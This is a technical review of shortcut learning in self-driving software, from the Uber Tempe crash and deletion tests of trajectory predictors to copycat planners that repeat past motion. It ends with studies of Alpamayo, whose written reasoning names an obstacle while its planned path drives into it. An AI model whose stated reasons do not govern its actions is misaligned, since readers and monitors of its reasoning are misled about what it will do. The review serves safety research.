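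Once the software recognised the danger, other rules delayed the braking. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber's software classified a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very rapid build-up of braking. The software then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the human operator could take over. Uber added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

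In Tempe, the delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. When it started, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was roughly 22 metres from the woman, but it needed about 27 metres to stop with the hardest braking the system was permitted. It hit her at about 63 km/h. On a rough calculation that ignores brake lag, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed to about 55 km/h with the slow build-up of braking that Uber allowed at the time, and to below 40 km/h with the faster build-up it adopted later.

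After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its type changed. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018 and told the NTSB that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version also contained other changes, so this test does not isolate the effect of the prediction rules.

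The NTSB treats the missing goal and the discarded history as features of the design, so these false assumptions were programmed rather than learned. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had sometimes encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, but this experience would not have changed a programmed rule. The unstable classification might have come from a learned model, although the NTSB did not trace its cause. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it named Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

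### Deleting road users that did not matter

A crash record can show that a prediction was wrong, but it may not show which input misled the model. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested one possible influence directly by deleting road users that should have made no difference. The team, from Google and Waymo, asked people to watch 20-second recordings from the validation part of the Waymo dataset and mark every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. Five people labelled each scene. They were told to include a road user if in doubt, and the researchers counted it as causal if even one person had marked it. On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. Their average distance from the Waymo car was 28 metres, compared with 49 metres for all road users.

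The researchers then deleted the non-causal road users and asked the models to predict the path of the Waymo car that made the recording. The car's true path stayed the same, so a model that relied only on relevant road users should have given the same predictions. They tested six versions of three models: MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer.

The average error hardly changed. For MultiPath++, minADE rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. Errors in individual scenes changed more, but the prediction improved in 43% of scenes, and these gains offset many of the losses. Roelofs and colleagues therefore measured the size of the change in each scene, ignoring its direction. This averaged 0.07 to 0.23 metres, depending on the model, or 25% to 38% of the original error. The table gives the average across all six versions for each kind of deletion.

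| Road users deleted | Average size of the change in error |
|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal | 0.131 m |
| Non-causal, equal in number to the causal ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary | 0.089 m |

The error changed little in most scenes, but it changed by more than a metre in some and by up to eight metres in a few. In one scene, some of the predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. In another, the model predicted that the car would most likely slow down, although the road had become emptier.

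These results do not prove that the models had learned shortcuts. Removing every non-causal road user can leave an unusually empty scene, and the models may fail because they saw few such scenes in training. The much smaller effect of deleting an equal number supports this explanation, although it is not zero. In a queue of cars, labellers also had to mark only the one directly ahead as causal, even though braking by the first car would eventually affect the driver. A model could therefore have good reason to use the cars further along.

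Roelofs and colleagues also found some signs that MultiPath++ relied on false cues. When they trained it until it overfitted, it became more sensitive to the deletions. Some predictions also broke the rules of the road after a deletion, which suggests that the model had used parked or passing cars to work out where it could drive, even though it had a map. This cue works well until a car is somewhere unusual, such as across a lane after a crash.

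Using more training data and randomly removing stationary road users during training both reduced the sensitivity, but neither eliminated it. As the training set grew from 10% of the available data to all of it, the relative change for one version of MultiPath++ fell from 37% to 25%. Removing stationary road users reduced the size of the change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also improved the model's ordinary accuracy.

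### Newer tests of prediction models

Later predictors seem to distinguish better between relevant and irrelevant road users. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) applied the same labels to two of them, MTR and EDA. Deleting the non-causal road users changed the error by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, while deleting the causal ones changed it by 62% and 73%. In the 2022 tests, the two deletions had nearly equal effects. But Jost and colleagues trained their models on only a fifth of the Waymo dataset, so the comparison with 2022 is not a clean measure of progress.

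They also used Shapley values to estimate how much each road user improved or worsened a prediction. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding a road user to different combinations of the others. The table gives minADE in metres for three models. The figures are comparable only within a row, because the tests differed between rows.

| Model and dataset | No surrounding road users | All of them | Only the helpful ones |
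|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.116 | 1.053 | 0.961 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.893 | 0.700 | 0.695 |
| BeTop, Waymo | 1.221 | 0.988 | 0.912 |

For QEANet, harmful information from some road users cancelled much of the benefit from others. MTR had almost none of this problem. The last column overstates the potential gain because the researchers used the true path to choose the helpful road users, which a car on the road cannot do. Choosing them this way would improve the score even if some had helped only by chance.

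Retraining gave a stronger sign of false cues. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random starting points. The five models disagreed about which road users were helpful almost as much as expected by chance. If each had learned what influences a driver, they should have agreed far more often. The researchers then added a component that limits how much information about surrounding road users reaches the prediction. It reduced the effect of deleting non-causal road users to 11.6% for MTR and 14.8% for EDA, but MTR was no better at identifying the road users that mattered. Guo and colleagues have applied a similar deletion test to whole planners.

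Relying more on the map might not solve the problem. In tests on drone recordings of mixed traffic, *HetroD* (2026) found that a change of map increased MTR's error by 166%, while recordings from a different time made little difference. *MoCAR* (2026) reports that most of its model's errors occur when it predicts the path that best fits the map but the road user makes a less common or later manoeuvre. In an emergency, such a model could keep predicting that a swerving car will stay in its lane until it is too late to brake.

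## Planners that copy the driver's past actions

A planner can learn false cues from the car's own motion as well as from other road users. The car's *ego status* is its current speed, acceleration and turning rate, given to the model as input, and its *ego history* is the past values of these. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a planner can match a recording closely by continuing the recorded motion. It then fails when the situation requires a different action, as it does at the start of every emergency. Researchers have tested for this fault by adding, removing or altering the motion inputs and measuring how the driving changes.

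### The brake light on the dashboard

De Haan and colleagues imagine two models trained to imitate the same driver, whose car has a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. One model receives the whole view from the driver's seat, and the other receives the same view with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the model with the masked view brakes for pedestrians. The model with the full view drives worse despite having more information, because it brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only once the car is braking.

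A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, explains why the light predicts braking so well. Two chains start from the same moment:

- person in the road a moment ago → driver braked a moment ago → light on now
- person in the road a moment ago → person in the road now → driver brakes now

The light and the braking occur together because they have a common cause, but the light does not cause the braking. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous scene and the previous action together as the confounder. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would not brake in response. So P(brake | light on) is close to one, but P(brake | do(light on)) is no higher than the overall probability of braking.

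Testing the model on new recordings of the same driver cannot reveal the mistake, because both chains are intact in them. But when the model drives, its own last action controls the light. If it has not braked, the light stays off, so it does not brake.

Many planners receive the car's recent positions, which carry information similar to a picture of the dashboard, an input few planners receive. De Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained two versions of the same network to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past path as an input lowered validation perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out actions, from 0.989 to 0.834. But when the networks drove in the game, the version with the past path had more collisions (6.49 versus 3.38), needed more interventions (2.94 versus 1.30), and travelled little more than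 half as far.

The collision counts varied widely (±2.55 without the history and ±5.72 with it), so they are not conclusive on their own. But all three driving measures got worse with the history, while the score on held-out recordings got better. Ordinary overfitting would have made that score worse too.

Wang and colleagues did not trace the result to a false cue, so de Haan and colleagues set up simpler tasks in which they controlled the cue. In the video game Pong, they printed the player's previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. They trained the same network on the same demonstrations with and without the number. The model that received the number predicted held-out actions better but earned fewer points when it played.

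They propose a remedy called *targeted intervention*. They divide the input into n features, each of which may or may not cause the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They train one network to act under any of these graphs by blanking random sets of features. The network then performs the task with different sets blanked, and they use the rewards to choose which features to keep. In two simple control tasks, the method found the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, it restored the score to that of a comparable model that never received the number.

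The procedure has to run bad candidates to reject them, so for a car it would need a simulator. Even in a simulator, a candidate that ignored pedestrians would get a perfect score unless a pedestrian stepped out. The procedure also needs features that keep causes and nuisance variables separate. When the researchers deliberately mixed the features of one task, the results got worse. To obtain suitable features, they compressed each game screen into 30 or 50 numbers. A street scene would probably need many more, and they did not test the procedure on driving.

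### Right 99 times in 100

In the most common form of causal confusion, the misleading cue is the driver's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*.

Suppose a recording has 100 frames. The driver cruises for the first 60 and brakes for a person in the last 40. A model that repeats the driver's action from the previous frame is right in 99 of them. It is wrong only at frame 61, when braking must begin. By frame 62, its input includes the driver's braking, so it is right again.

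Repeating the previous action scored 99% in the open-loop test, where a human driver made the first move to the brake. When the model drives, no human makes that move, so the model keeps repeating its own cruising from frame 61 onward. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and a person is 28 metres ahead at frame 61, the car hits the person about 40 frames later without having slowed.

Wen and colleagues propose that planners copy past actions when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the model can easily recover past actions from its input. Driving usually meets both conditions. In CARLA100, a public set of 100 hours of simulated driving, the steering and acceleration barely change from one frame to the next 69% of the time (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*). Withholding the pedal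 positions from the model does not prevent copying, because a few successive images show whether the car is speeding up or slowing down.

To test whether cloned models repeat their past actions, Wen and colleagues took models controlling six simulated robots and trained a small network to predict each model's next action from its previous nine. For every robot, the clone was easier to predict than the expert it had copied. For a one-legged hopping robot, the network's error on the clone was about an eighth of its error on the expert. Some clones controlling a running robot never started to move. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to perform worse, but six robots are too few to establish a firm relationship.

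The same group explained why training favours the copying rule in a second paper, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021). In the 100-frame example, a rival model that responds to the road might brake correctly at frame 61 but also brake briefly for a shadow in two earlier frames. It is wrong twice, more often than the copycat, so behaviour cloning prefers the copycat. More generally, training favours the copycat if the driver does something unpredictable in fewer frames than the best-driving model gets wrong. This argument, which the group admits is not fully rigorous, implies that calm, smooth recordings make training favour copying more, and most recorded driving is calm and smooth.

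### Cars that do not set off again

A planner can learn to copy the driver's past actions even if it receives no history. Codevilla and colleagues gave their planner one image and the car's current speed. The speed was enough to cause the inertia problem, in which a stopped car tends to stay stopped. They counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without any throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. They trained models on between 2 and 100 hours of simulated driving, and the share of inertia failures grew with the amount of data. In most tests, including those in dense traffic, the models trained on 10 hours drove best.

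All the recordings came from one small simulated town, so the extra hours added many more waits at red lights but few new situations. Recordings from many cities might not cause the same decline, but they would still contain many waits. The rule also has a more dangerous counterpart at speed, because a moving car in the logs nearly always keeps moving.

To reduce the dependence on speed, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed through the same layers that process the image. This *speed prediction* encourages those layers to pick up visual cues such as traffic lights and free space ahead. In the training town, the share of successful runs rose from 72% to 83% in regular traffic and from 28% to 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, it rose from 13% to 24% in dense traffic but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

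Some cars still failed to set off, and the researchers say that speed prediction is not a final solution. One likely weakness is that the extra task rewards the model for using any visual cue that accompanies the car's speed, whether or not that cue is a reason to drive at that speed.

Chance also affects how a trained model drives. Codevilla and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. One ran into other vehicles much more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. Testing one trained model therefore gives only weak evidence of how another model trained on the same data will behave.

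Chuang and colleagues tested for the same rule by altering the planner's past images. Their planner received the current image and the six before it, but not the car's speed. They took moments when the car was moving and the planner was correctly driving on, and replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. A planner that responded to the road should have kept driving, but a standard cloned planner stopped in 40.9% of cases.

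Because only the history changed, the test shows that the planner's decision depended on it. But freezing the images also makes everything else appear to stand still, including a moving car ahead, so the 40.9% may include some reasonable stops.

### Weakening the link to the past

The simplest way to prevent copying is to give the planner only the current image. But a single image does not show whether a pedestrian is standing at the kerb or stepping off it, so researchers have looked for ways to keep the history while making copying harder.

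In 2019, Bansal and colleagues proposed randomly removing the history of past motion during training, so that the planner has to find other cues. Wen and colleagues added an adversary, a second network that tried to infer the driver's previous action from the planner's internal features, and penalised the planner whenever the adversary succeeded. They also gave the adversary the driver's current action, so that the planner could keep any information about the past that it needed to choose that action.

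The 2021 method of Wen and colleagues gives extra weight to moments of change. They first train a small network to predict the driver's action from past actions alone. Its errors are largest when the driver does something new, so those frames count for more in training the planner. In the 100-frame example, if frame 61 counts 20 times, the total weight is 119 and the copycat's error rises from 1% to 20/119, or about 17%. The error of the model that brakes for shadows stays below 2%, so training now leads to that model instead.

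Chuang and colleagues split the planner into two branches. The first receives the history and learns to predict only how the action will change, a task for which the previous action is little help. The second receives the first branch's features and the current image, and chooses the action.

The table gives the percentage of runs that each method completed in dense CARLA traffic. Wen and colleagues ran the 2021 tests, and Chuang and colleagues ran the 2022 test. The figures are comparable only within a column.

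| Method | 2021, speed given | 2021, speed withheld | 2022, speed withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Current and six past images | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| Past images hidden at random | 34.0 | 25.3 | 35.6 |
| Adversary | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| Extra weight on moments of change | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Separate branch for changes | Not tested | Not tested | 52.0 |

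Randomly hiding past inputs made almost no difference. Adversarial training had worked on simpler robot tasks, but it helped little or not at all with camera images. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to how hard such training is on inputs that large.

Extra weight on moments of change helped in all three tests. The weighted planner did far better than a single-image planner with no history when the car's speed was not an input, but only matched it when the speed was included. Wen and colleagues suggest that in this fairly light traffic, the car's own speed was the main information missing from a single image. If so, the test that included speed could not show much benefit from history.

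When this method's weights were too high, the planner learned too little from ordinary frames and sometimes failed even to follow its lane. The method would also put extra weight on a driver's mistakes, because braking suddenly for no reason is just as unpredictable as braking for a child.

The separate branch did best in the 2022 test. With frozen images, it also cut the share of wrong stops to 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for extra weighting. But it failed in nearly half of the ordinary runs, and its planner could still recover some information about the previous action.

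These experiments are now mainly of historical interest as measures of driving ability. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that other methods already drove better in CARLA in 2022. Comparing the methods is still useful because all the planners in a column trained on the same recordings.

In gaze supervision, developers record where human drivers look and train the model to rely on the same parts of the image, rather than hiding the false cue. This might well stop a model from relying on a dashboard light or a building façade, but it cannot directly stop a planner from relying on the car's speed, which is usually a separate numerical input. The method also requires human drivers, and the CARLA recordings came from an automated one. Drivers may also look at something that does not affect their decision, or use something they noticed a moment earlier and are no longer looking at.

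### A planner without cameras

The same shortcut appeared in end-to-end planners tested on nuScenes, a public dataset of about 1,000 short drives, mainly in Boston and Singapore. The usual open-loop test on nuScenes measures how far a planned path is from the path the driver actually took over the next three seconds.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner with no cameras or lidar. Its input was 21 numbers covering the car's last four positions and headings, its speed, its acceleration and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network had about 283,000 parameters, roughly a fifth as many as the one Kieto trained. Its average distance error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD-Base, a leading planner with cameras.

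Part of the camera-free planner's success came from the command. On nuScenes, the command is commonly "left" or "right" if the recorded car moves more than two metres to that side in the next three seconds, so it contains some information about the path the planner has to predict. Without the command, the planner's error was 0.35 metres, still slightly lower than VAD-Base's.

VAD-Base had a lower collision rate than Zhai and colleagues' planner, at 0.14% against 0.19%. But Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference amounts to only two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision check was also unreliable. It divided the road into half-metre squares, a grid so coarse that about 2% of the human drivers' own paths counted as collisions, although none of those drivers had hit anything. Zhai and colleagues call their planner an impractical toy and expect planners that use sensors to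 be much safer.

A good score for a planner without cameras proves that the test does not require them, but not that planners with cameras ignore the images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined whether they do by comparing versions of VAD-Base and another leading planner, UniAD, with and without ego status. They also built a camera-free planner that did not receive past positions, because those come from a human driver and could reveal too much. Besides the usual measures, they counted how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road.

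| Planner | Ego status | Distance error | Collisions | Crossed road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-Base | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD-Base | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Camera-free planner | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Adding ego status to VAD-Base cut its distance error by about 70%. Driving straight at the current speed produced a smaller distance error than either camera planner without ego status, probably because the recorded car was going straight in 73.9% of the data. Cameras made more difference on the road-edge measure, where the camera-free planner did clearly worse than UniAD.

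Li and colleagues found the most direct evidence by altering the inputs of VAD, which had learned to plan mainly from its own motion. When they replaced all its camera images with blank ones, VAD could no longer detect objects or map the road, but its planned paths became only slightly worse. When they changed the speed input, the paths changed a great deal, and a false reading of 100 metres per second produced absurd ones.

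These results are averages over mostly uneventful driving, so they could hide a few scenes in which the images mattered. Still, a planner that produces nearly the same path without its cameras reacts to little of what they show. Li and colleagues say that removing ego status would not fix the test, because the scenes would still be too simple and the measures too weak.

Work since UniAD and VAD has tried to correct the training as well as the test. *CausalVAD* (Tang et al., 2026) applies causal adjustment to a planner. For a planner that copies past motion, an adjustment would compare scenes with the same past motion but different hazards. Such pairs are scarce. In the 100-frame example, only frame 61 distinguishes the effect of the road from that of the previous action. The method also has to estimate the hidden confounder from the same recordings that contain the false link. More recent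 models that write out their reasoning before they drive can also depend heavily on ego history.

### Steering for the next target point

Route information can also act as a shortcut. In many CARLA tests, the planner receives a series of *target points*, map positions in the middle of the lane that are about 30 metres apart on average. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) investigated why planners with target points recovered so well from their own steering errors without being trained to.

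One version of TransFuser, a widely used planner, was trained with target points and another with simple commands such as "turn right". The version with commands completed 56% of its route on average and strayed from it 0.86 times per kilometre. The version with target points completed 84% and never strayed.

The researchers then forced cars out of their lanes. The planners that were given target points steered towards the nearest one, even when the car was in a position unlike any in their training data. The recorded driver always passed through the target points, so a planner can learn to aim for them instead of following the road.

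When the next target point is close, steering toward it brings the car back to the middle of its lane, but when the point lies beyond a bend, the car may cut the corner and enter the oncoming lane. In one such case, TransFuser mapped the road fairly accurately but planned a path that did not follow the map. A car that has just swerved around an obstacle would be in a similar position, and whether it recovered safely could depend on where the next target point was.

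Jaeger and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way TransFuser averaged its features over the whole scene, which lost information about where things were. They replaced this step with a decoder that keeps positions, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. They then added training images from a simulated camera that they shifted and turned at random, each paired with the correct path back to the lane, and the rate fell to 0.10. The planner still needed accurate target points from a map.

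Another hidden bias affects how planners choose their speed. The driver in the recordings used only four target speeds: 29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h. TransFuser also produced speeds in between, because it had to give a single answer and averaging kept its training error low. This sometimes helped by slowing the car when the situation was unclear, for example when a cyclist might cut in. When the researchers made a version of the planner always choose the most likely of the four speeds, it hit other vehicles 1.25 times per kilometre, compared with 0.70 for the original. But averaging between driving on and stopping only slows the car, which may not be enough in an emergency.

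### The same past with a different destination

A test on ordinary recordings cannot distinguish copying from good planning, because a car's past and future motion nearly always match. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, therefore built a closed-loop test in which the same past motion can be followed by different correct motions. They kept the first second of 3,888 scenes from the Waymo dataset and generated new destinations that the car could reach by going straight, turning or changing lanes, which gave about 9,100 cases. In each, the planner had to drive to the destination among simulated cars.

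They used MTR, the prediction model that Jost and colleagues also tested, as a planner. They compared it with a version that added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. That version was rewarded for making progress and reaching the destination, and penalized for collisions, leaving the road and jerky driving. "Stuck" covers every run that didn't end in one of the other three ways.

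| Planner | Destinations | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, most likely path | Original | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| MTR, most likely path | Varied | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| MTR, path nearest the destination | Varied | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| MTR with reinforcement learning | Original | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| MTR with reinforcement learning | Varied | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

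The drop from 51.0% to 20.6% overstates the effect of copying, because MTR's most likely path does not take the destination into account and the planner had no way to choose the correct turn. Zhou and colleagues regard that comparison as unfair and prefer the version that picks whichever of MTR's six predicted paths ends nearest the destination. That version arrived in 30.8% of cases. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from the new routes being harder, since many include a turn or a lane change.

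Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the stuck runs, but many of those runs ended in collisions or departures from the road instead. With the original destinations, the collision rate more than doubled. Making the penalties for colliding and leaving the road five times larger reduced departures from 26.8% to 23.9%, but collisions rose from 23.0% to 27.3%.

The collision rates also include some crashes that were not the planner's fault. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the human driver's path among the simulated cars, a collision occurred in 17.6% of scenes, because those cars did not move as the real ones had. The test also varies the destination but not the hazards, so a planner could learn to turn as required and still keep cruising when a person steps into the road.

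## Driving models that describe a hazard and fail to brake

Researchers have found cases in which a driving model's written reasoning correctly names an obstacle but its planned path runs into it. These *vision-language-action models* take in images and text and produce both written reasoning and a driving path. Developers expect the reasoning to improve decisions in situations that are rare in the training data. Writing down a reason before acting might also seem to make a model less likely to copy the car's past motion. The studies reporting these failures are recent preprints, and every collision they report happened in simulation.

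### From camera images to a sentence and a path

Most of this research concerns Alpamayo, a family of open models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first version, describes the design. The model converts images from several cameras and a record of the vehicle's recent motion into tokens, the units of data that a language model processes. A vision-language model then generates, one token at a time, a short text giving a driving decision and the reason for it, followed by a coarse path. A smaller network, the action expert, generates the final path using flow matching, a technique that adjusts random numbers in small steps until they form a realistic sequence of accelerations and turns. Different starting numbers give different paths, so the model can propose several for one scene.

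Alpamayo-1.5, the version used in most of the tests, has a vision-language model with 8.2 billion parameters and an action expert with 2.3 billion, according to NVIDIA. The path covers the next 6.4 seconds in 64 points. In one example, the text is an instruction to move slightly left to get farther from construction cones that stick out into the lane.

Alpamayo handles its data in a fixed order: images, ego history, text, path. Each item can depend on all the earlier ones. The text can therefore influence the path, but the images and the ego history can also influence it directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) defines a stricter arrangement, in which the input affects the action only by way of the text. With o for the images and the car's own state, z₁ to z_K for the steps of reasoning, and a for the action, the probability of the whole output is then

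p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · … · p(a | z_K)

The last factor does not contain the car's speed, so the speed could not override the word "stop". However, any mistake in the text would pass directly into the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes other models that derive the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. One reason for this design is that long texts take too long to generate in real time.

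### The developers' evidence

*Alpamayo-R1* argues that written reasoning can help in rare emergencies because the model can consider alternatives before choosing a path. A person or a monitoring program can also read the text, and trainers can reward the model for good reasons as well as good paths.

To create training data for NVIDIA's driving model, labellers found the moment in each clip when the driver made a decision, then chose at most one of seven speed decisions and at most one of eight steering decisions. They listed only the factors that influenced the decision and were visible beforehand. In earlier datasets, labellers often saw the whole clip, so their explanations could cite events that happened after the decision. NVIDIA trained the model on the new examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward sound reasoning, agreement between the text and the path, and good paths.

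*Alpamayo-R1* reports that its model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version trained only to produce paths. In closed-loop simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. Reinforcement learning improved agreement between the model's text and its path by 37%.

*Training Cars to Reason*, a summary of the work, reports a 35% fall in close encounters rather than 25%, from 17% of 75 simulated scenarios without reasoning to 11% with it. If each scenario ran once, the difference is four or five scenarios. The comparison model was also trained without the reasoning data, so the gain could come from the extra labels, which teach the network what matters in a scene, even if the text has little effect on the path when the car drives.

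### Three possible causes of a failure to brake

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, examined what happens when Alpamayo-1.5 approaches a stationary obstacle in its lane. One member of the team also works at NVIDIA. They distinguish three properties, any of which could be missing when the car fails to brake:

- *Availability*: the model's internal representation of the images contains the hazard.
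- *Action authority*: adding or removing the hazard, with everything else fixed, changes the path enough.
- *Ability to brake*: the path generator can produce a safe stop when it receives the necessary constraint directly. The paper calls this action-side sufficiency.

A model that lacks availability needs better perception, and one that cannot generate a stop needs a better path generator. If both are in order but the hazard has too little authority over the path, the model has what Cercola and colleagues call a *perception-action binding gap*. In simplified notation, the authority of a hazard is

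Δ(e) = D( q(o₁, e), q(o₀, e) )

where o₁ and o₀ are the images with and without the hazard, e is the ego history, q is the distribution of paths that the model generates, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. In practice, the team used simpler measures, such as how far the planned path reaches and how often it enters the obstacle. This is a counterfactual test, a comparison of the model's output on two scenes that differ in one chosen respect.

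### The same road with and without an obstacle

The team built matched pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator. Both scenes in a pair had the same site, lighting, ego history and camera positions, but only one contained a stationary obstacle, which was one of six kinds and stood 8 to 30 metres ahead. The main set had 144 scenes with an obstacle and 24 without, at six sites. A second set, at six other sites, had 91 scenes with an obstacle and 12 without. Alpamayo-1.5 generated six paths for each scene.

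In the main set, 58.1% of the paths entered the area of road the obstacle covered, compared with 65.0% at the other sites. To test availability, the researchers fitted a linear decoder, which used a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's representation of the images to predict whether an obstacle was present. It reached an AUC of 0.998, meaning it would score a random scene with an obstacle higher than a random scene without one 99.8% of the time.

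Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, planned paths entered the obstacle. Most of the paths at 8 metres slowed almost to a stop, but too late. The decoding result shows that information about the obstacle was available to the model in these scenes, which rules out a simple failure to detect it. It does not show that the model used the information, because a decoder can find information that a model never uses.

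To see whether the model would correct itself as it got closer, the researchers also ran Alpamayo-1.5 in closed loop, in three-dimensional reconstructions of real drives. In 24 of these, they placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. Front collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes that the model drove cleanly without the added vehicle, 13 ended in a front collision once it was added. Where the plans failed, stopping required a deceleration of at most 1.4 metres per second squared, a fifth of that in the earlier braking example.

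An inserted vehicle might look unnatural, so the team ran a stricter version of the test with a car that was already in the recording. In one run the car drove on as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a place it had occupied in the recording. In 24 scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 had to brake to avoid the stopped car. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the run in which the car drove on, but still touched the stopped car in 13 scenes. It never touched the car when the car drove on.

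### What sets the planned distance

The team then measured what the length of the planned path depended on, using 273 moments from real recordings in which the car was moving and a stationary object was 8 to 45 metres ahead. The length had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the object. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb and none required braking, so a good planner would also have carried on at its current speed.

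In 120 other clips, the researchers removed or replaced one input at a time. Removing the ego history changed the distance travelled along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and replacing the reasoning text changed it least. In a further 120 clips of roadworks, crowds and unusual driving, removing the ego history had about 12 times the effect of blanking the cameras. The cameras mattered much more for sideways movement. Part of the effect of ego history is legitimate, because any planner needs to know its current speed. Over 6.4 seconds, a car at 15 metres per second travels 64 metres further than one at 5. The matched scenes are better evidence of a fault, because they show that an obstacle changes the plan too little when the speed is fixed.

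In a further test, the researchers put a stopped car 8 metres ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to facing across it. The share of reasoning texts that included a call to stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance increased slightly, by 0.41 metres. Turning the car also changed the image, so Cercola and colleagues treat the result only as supporting evidence. If they measured the 8 metres to the car's centre, turning it also moved its nearest edge more than a metre further away, so a slightly longer path would be reasonable. Most paths at that range already came close to stopping, which left little room to shorten them further.

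### Adding a stopping constraint

To find out whether the action expert could brake at all, Cercola and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged and intervened while it generated a path. Flow matching builds the path in steps, and they added a correction to each step:

x_{k+1} = x_k + Δt · v(x_k, t_k; c) − η_k ∇E(x_k; s)

Here x_k is the unfinished path at step k, and t_k marks how far the generation has progressed. The function v gives the adjustment the model would normally make from its inputs c, and Δt is the step size. E is a penalty that grows as the path extends beyond a safe stopping point, s describes the obstacle, and η_k sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting the gradient ∇E pushes the path towards a lower penalty. To find the stopping point, the method subtracts half the obstacle's length, the distance from the car's reference point to its front bumper, and a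 safety margin from the distance to the obstacle's centre.

The correction worked well when the simulator supplied the obstacle's exact position and length. At 12, 20 and 30 metres, no guided path in the main set entered the obstacle. The remaining failures all occurred at 8 metres, where a car or truck left no room to stop. About a quarter of the original 58.1% therefore came from scenes where braking could not have helped.

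A car on the road does not receive exact positions, so the team also estimated the obstacle's presence and distance from Alpamayo's own visual representation. The table gives the share of paths that entered the obstacle.

| Source of the obstacle's position | Main sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Exact position | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Averaged features, wide front camera | 13.4% | 28.6% |
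| Averaged features, wide and telephoto cameras | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Features with their positions kept, wide front camera | 16.3% | 11.7% |

Averaging over the image lost information about where things were, and the estimates at the new sites placed nearby obstacles too far away. Keeping the position information removed most of that error. At the main sites, the averaged features from the wide camera seem to work better than the exact position, but the model using them also shortened its paths by 4.63 metres on empty roads, so it avoided some obstacles because of a tendency to brake even when the road was clear.

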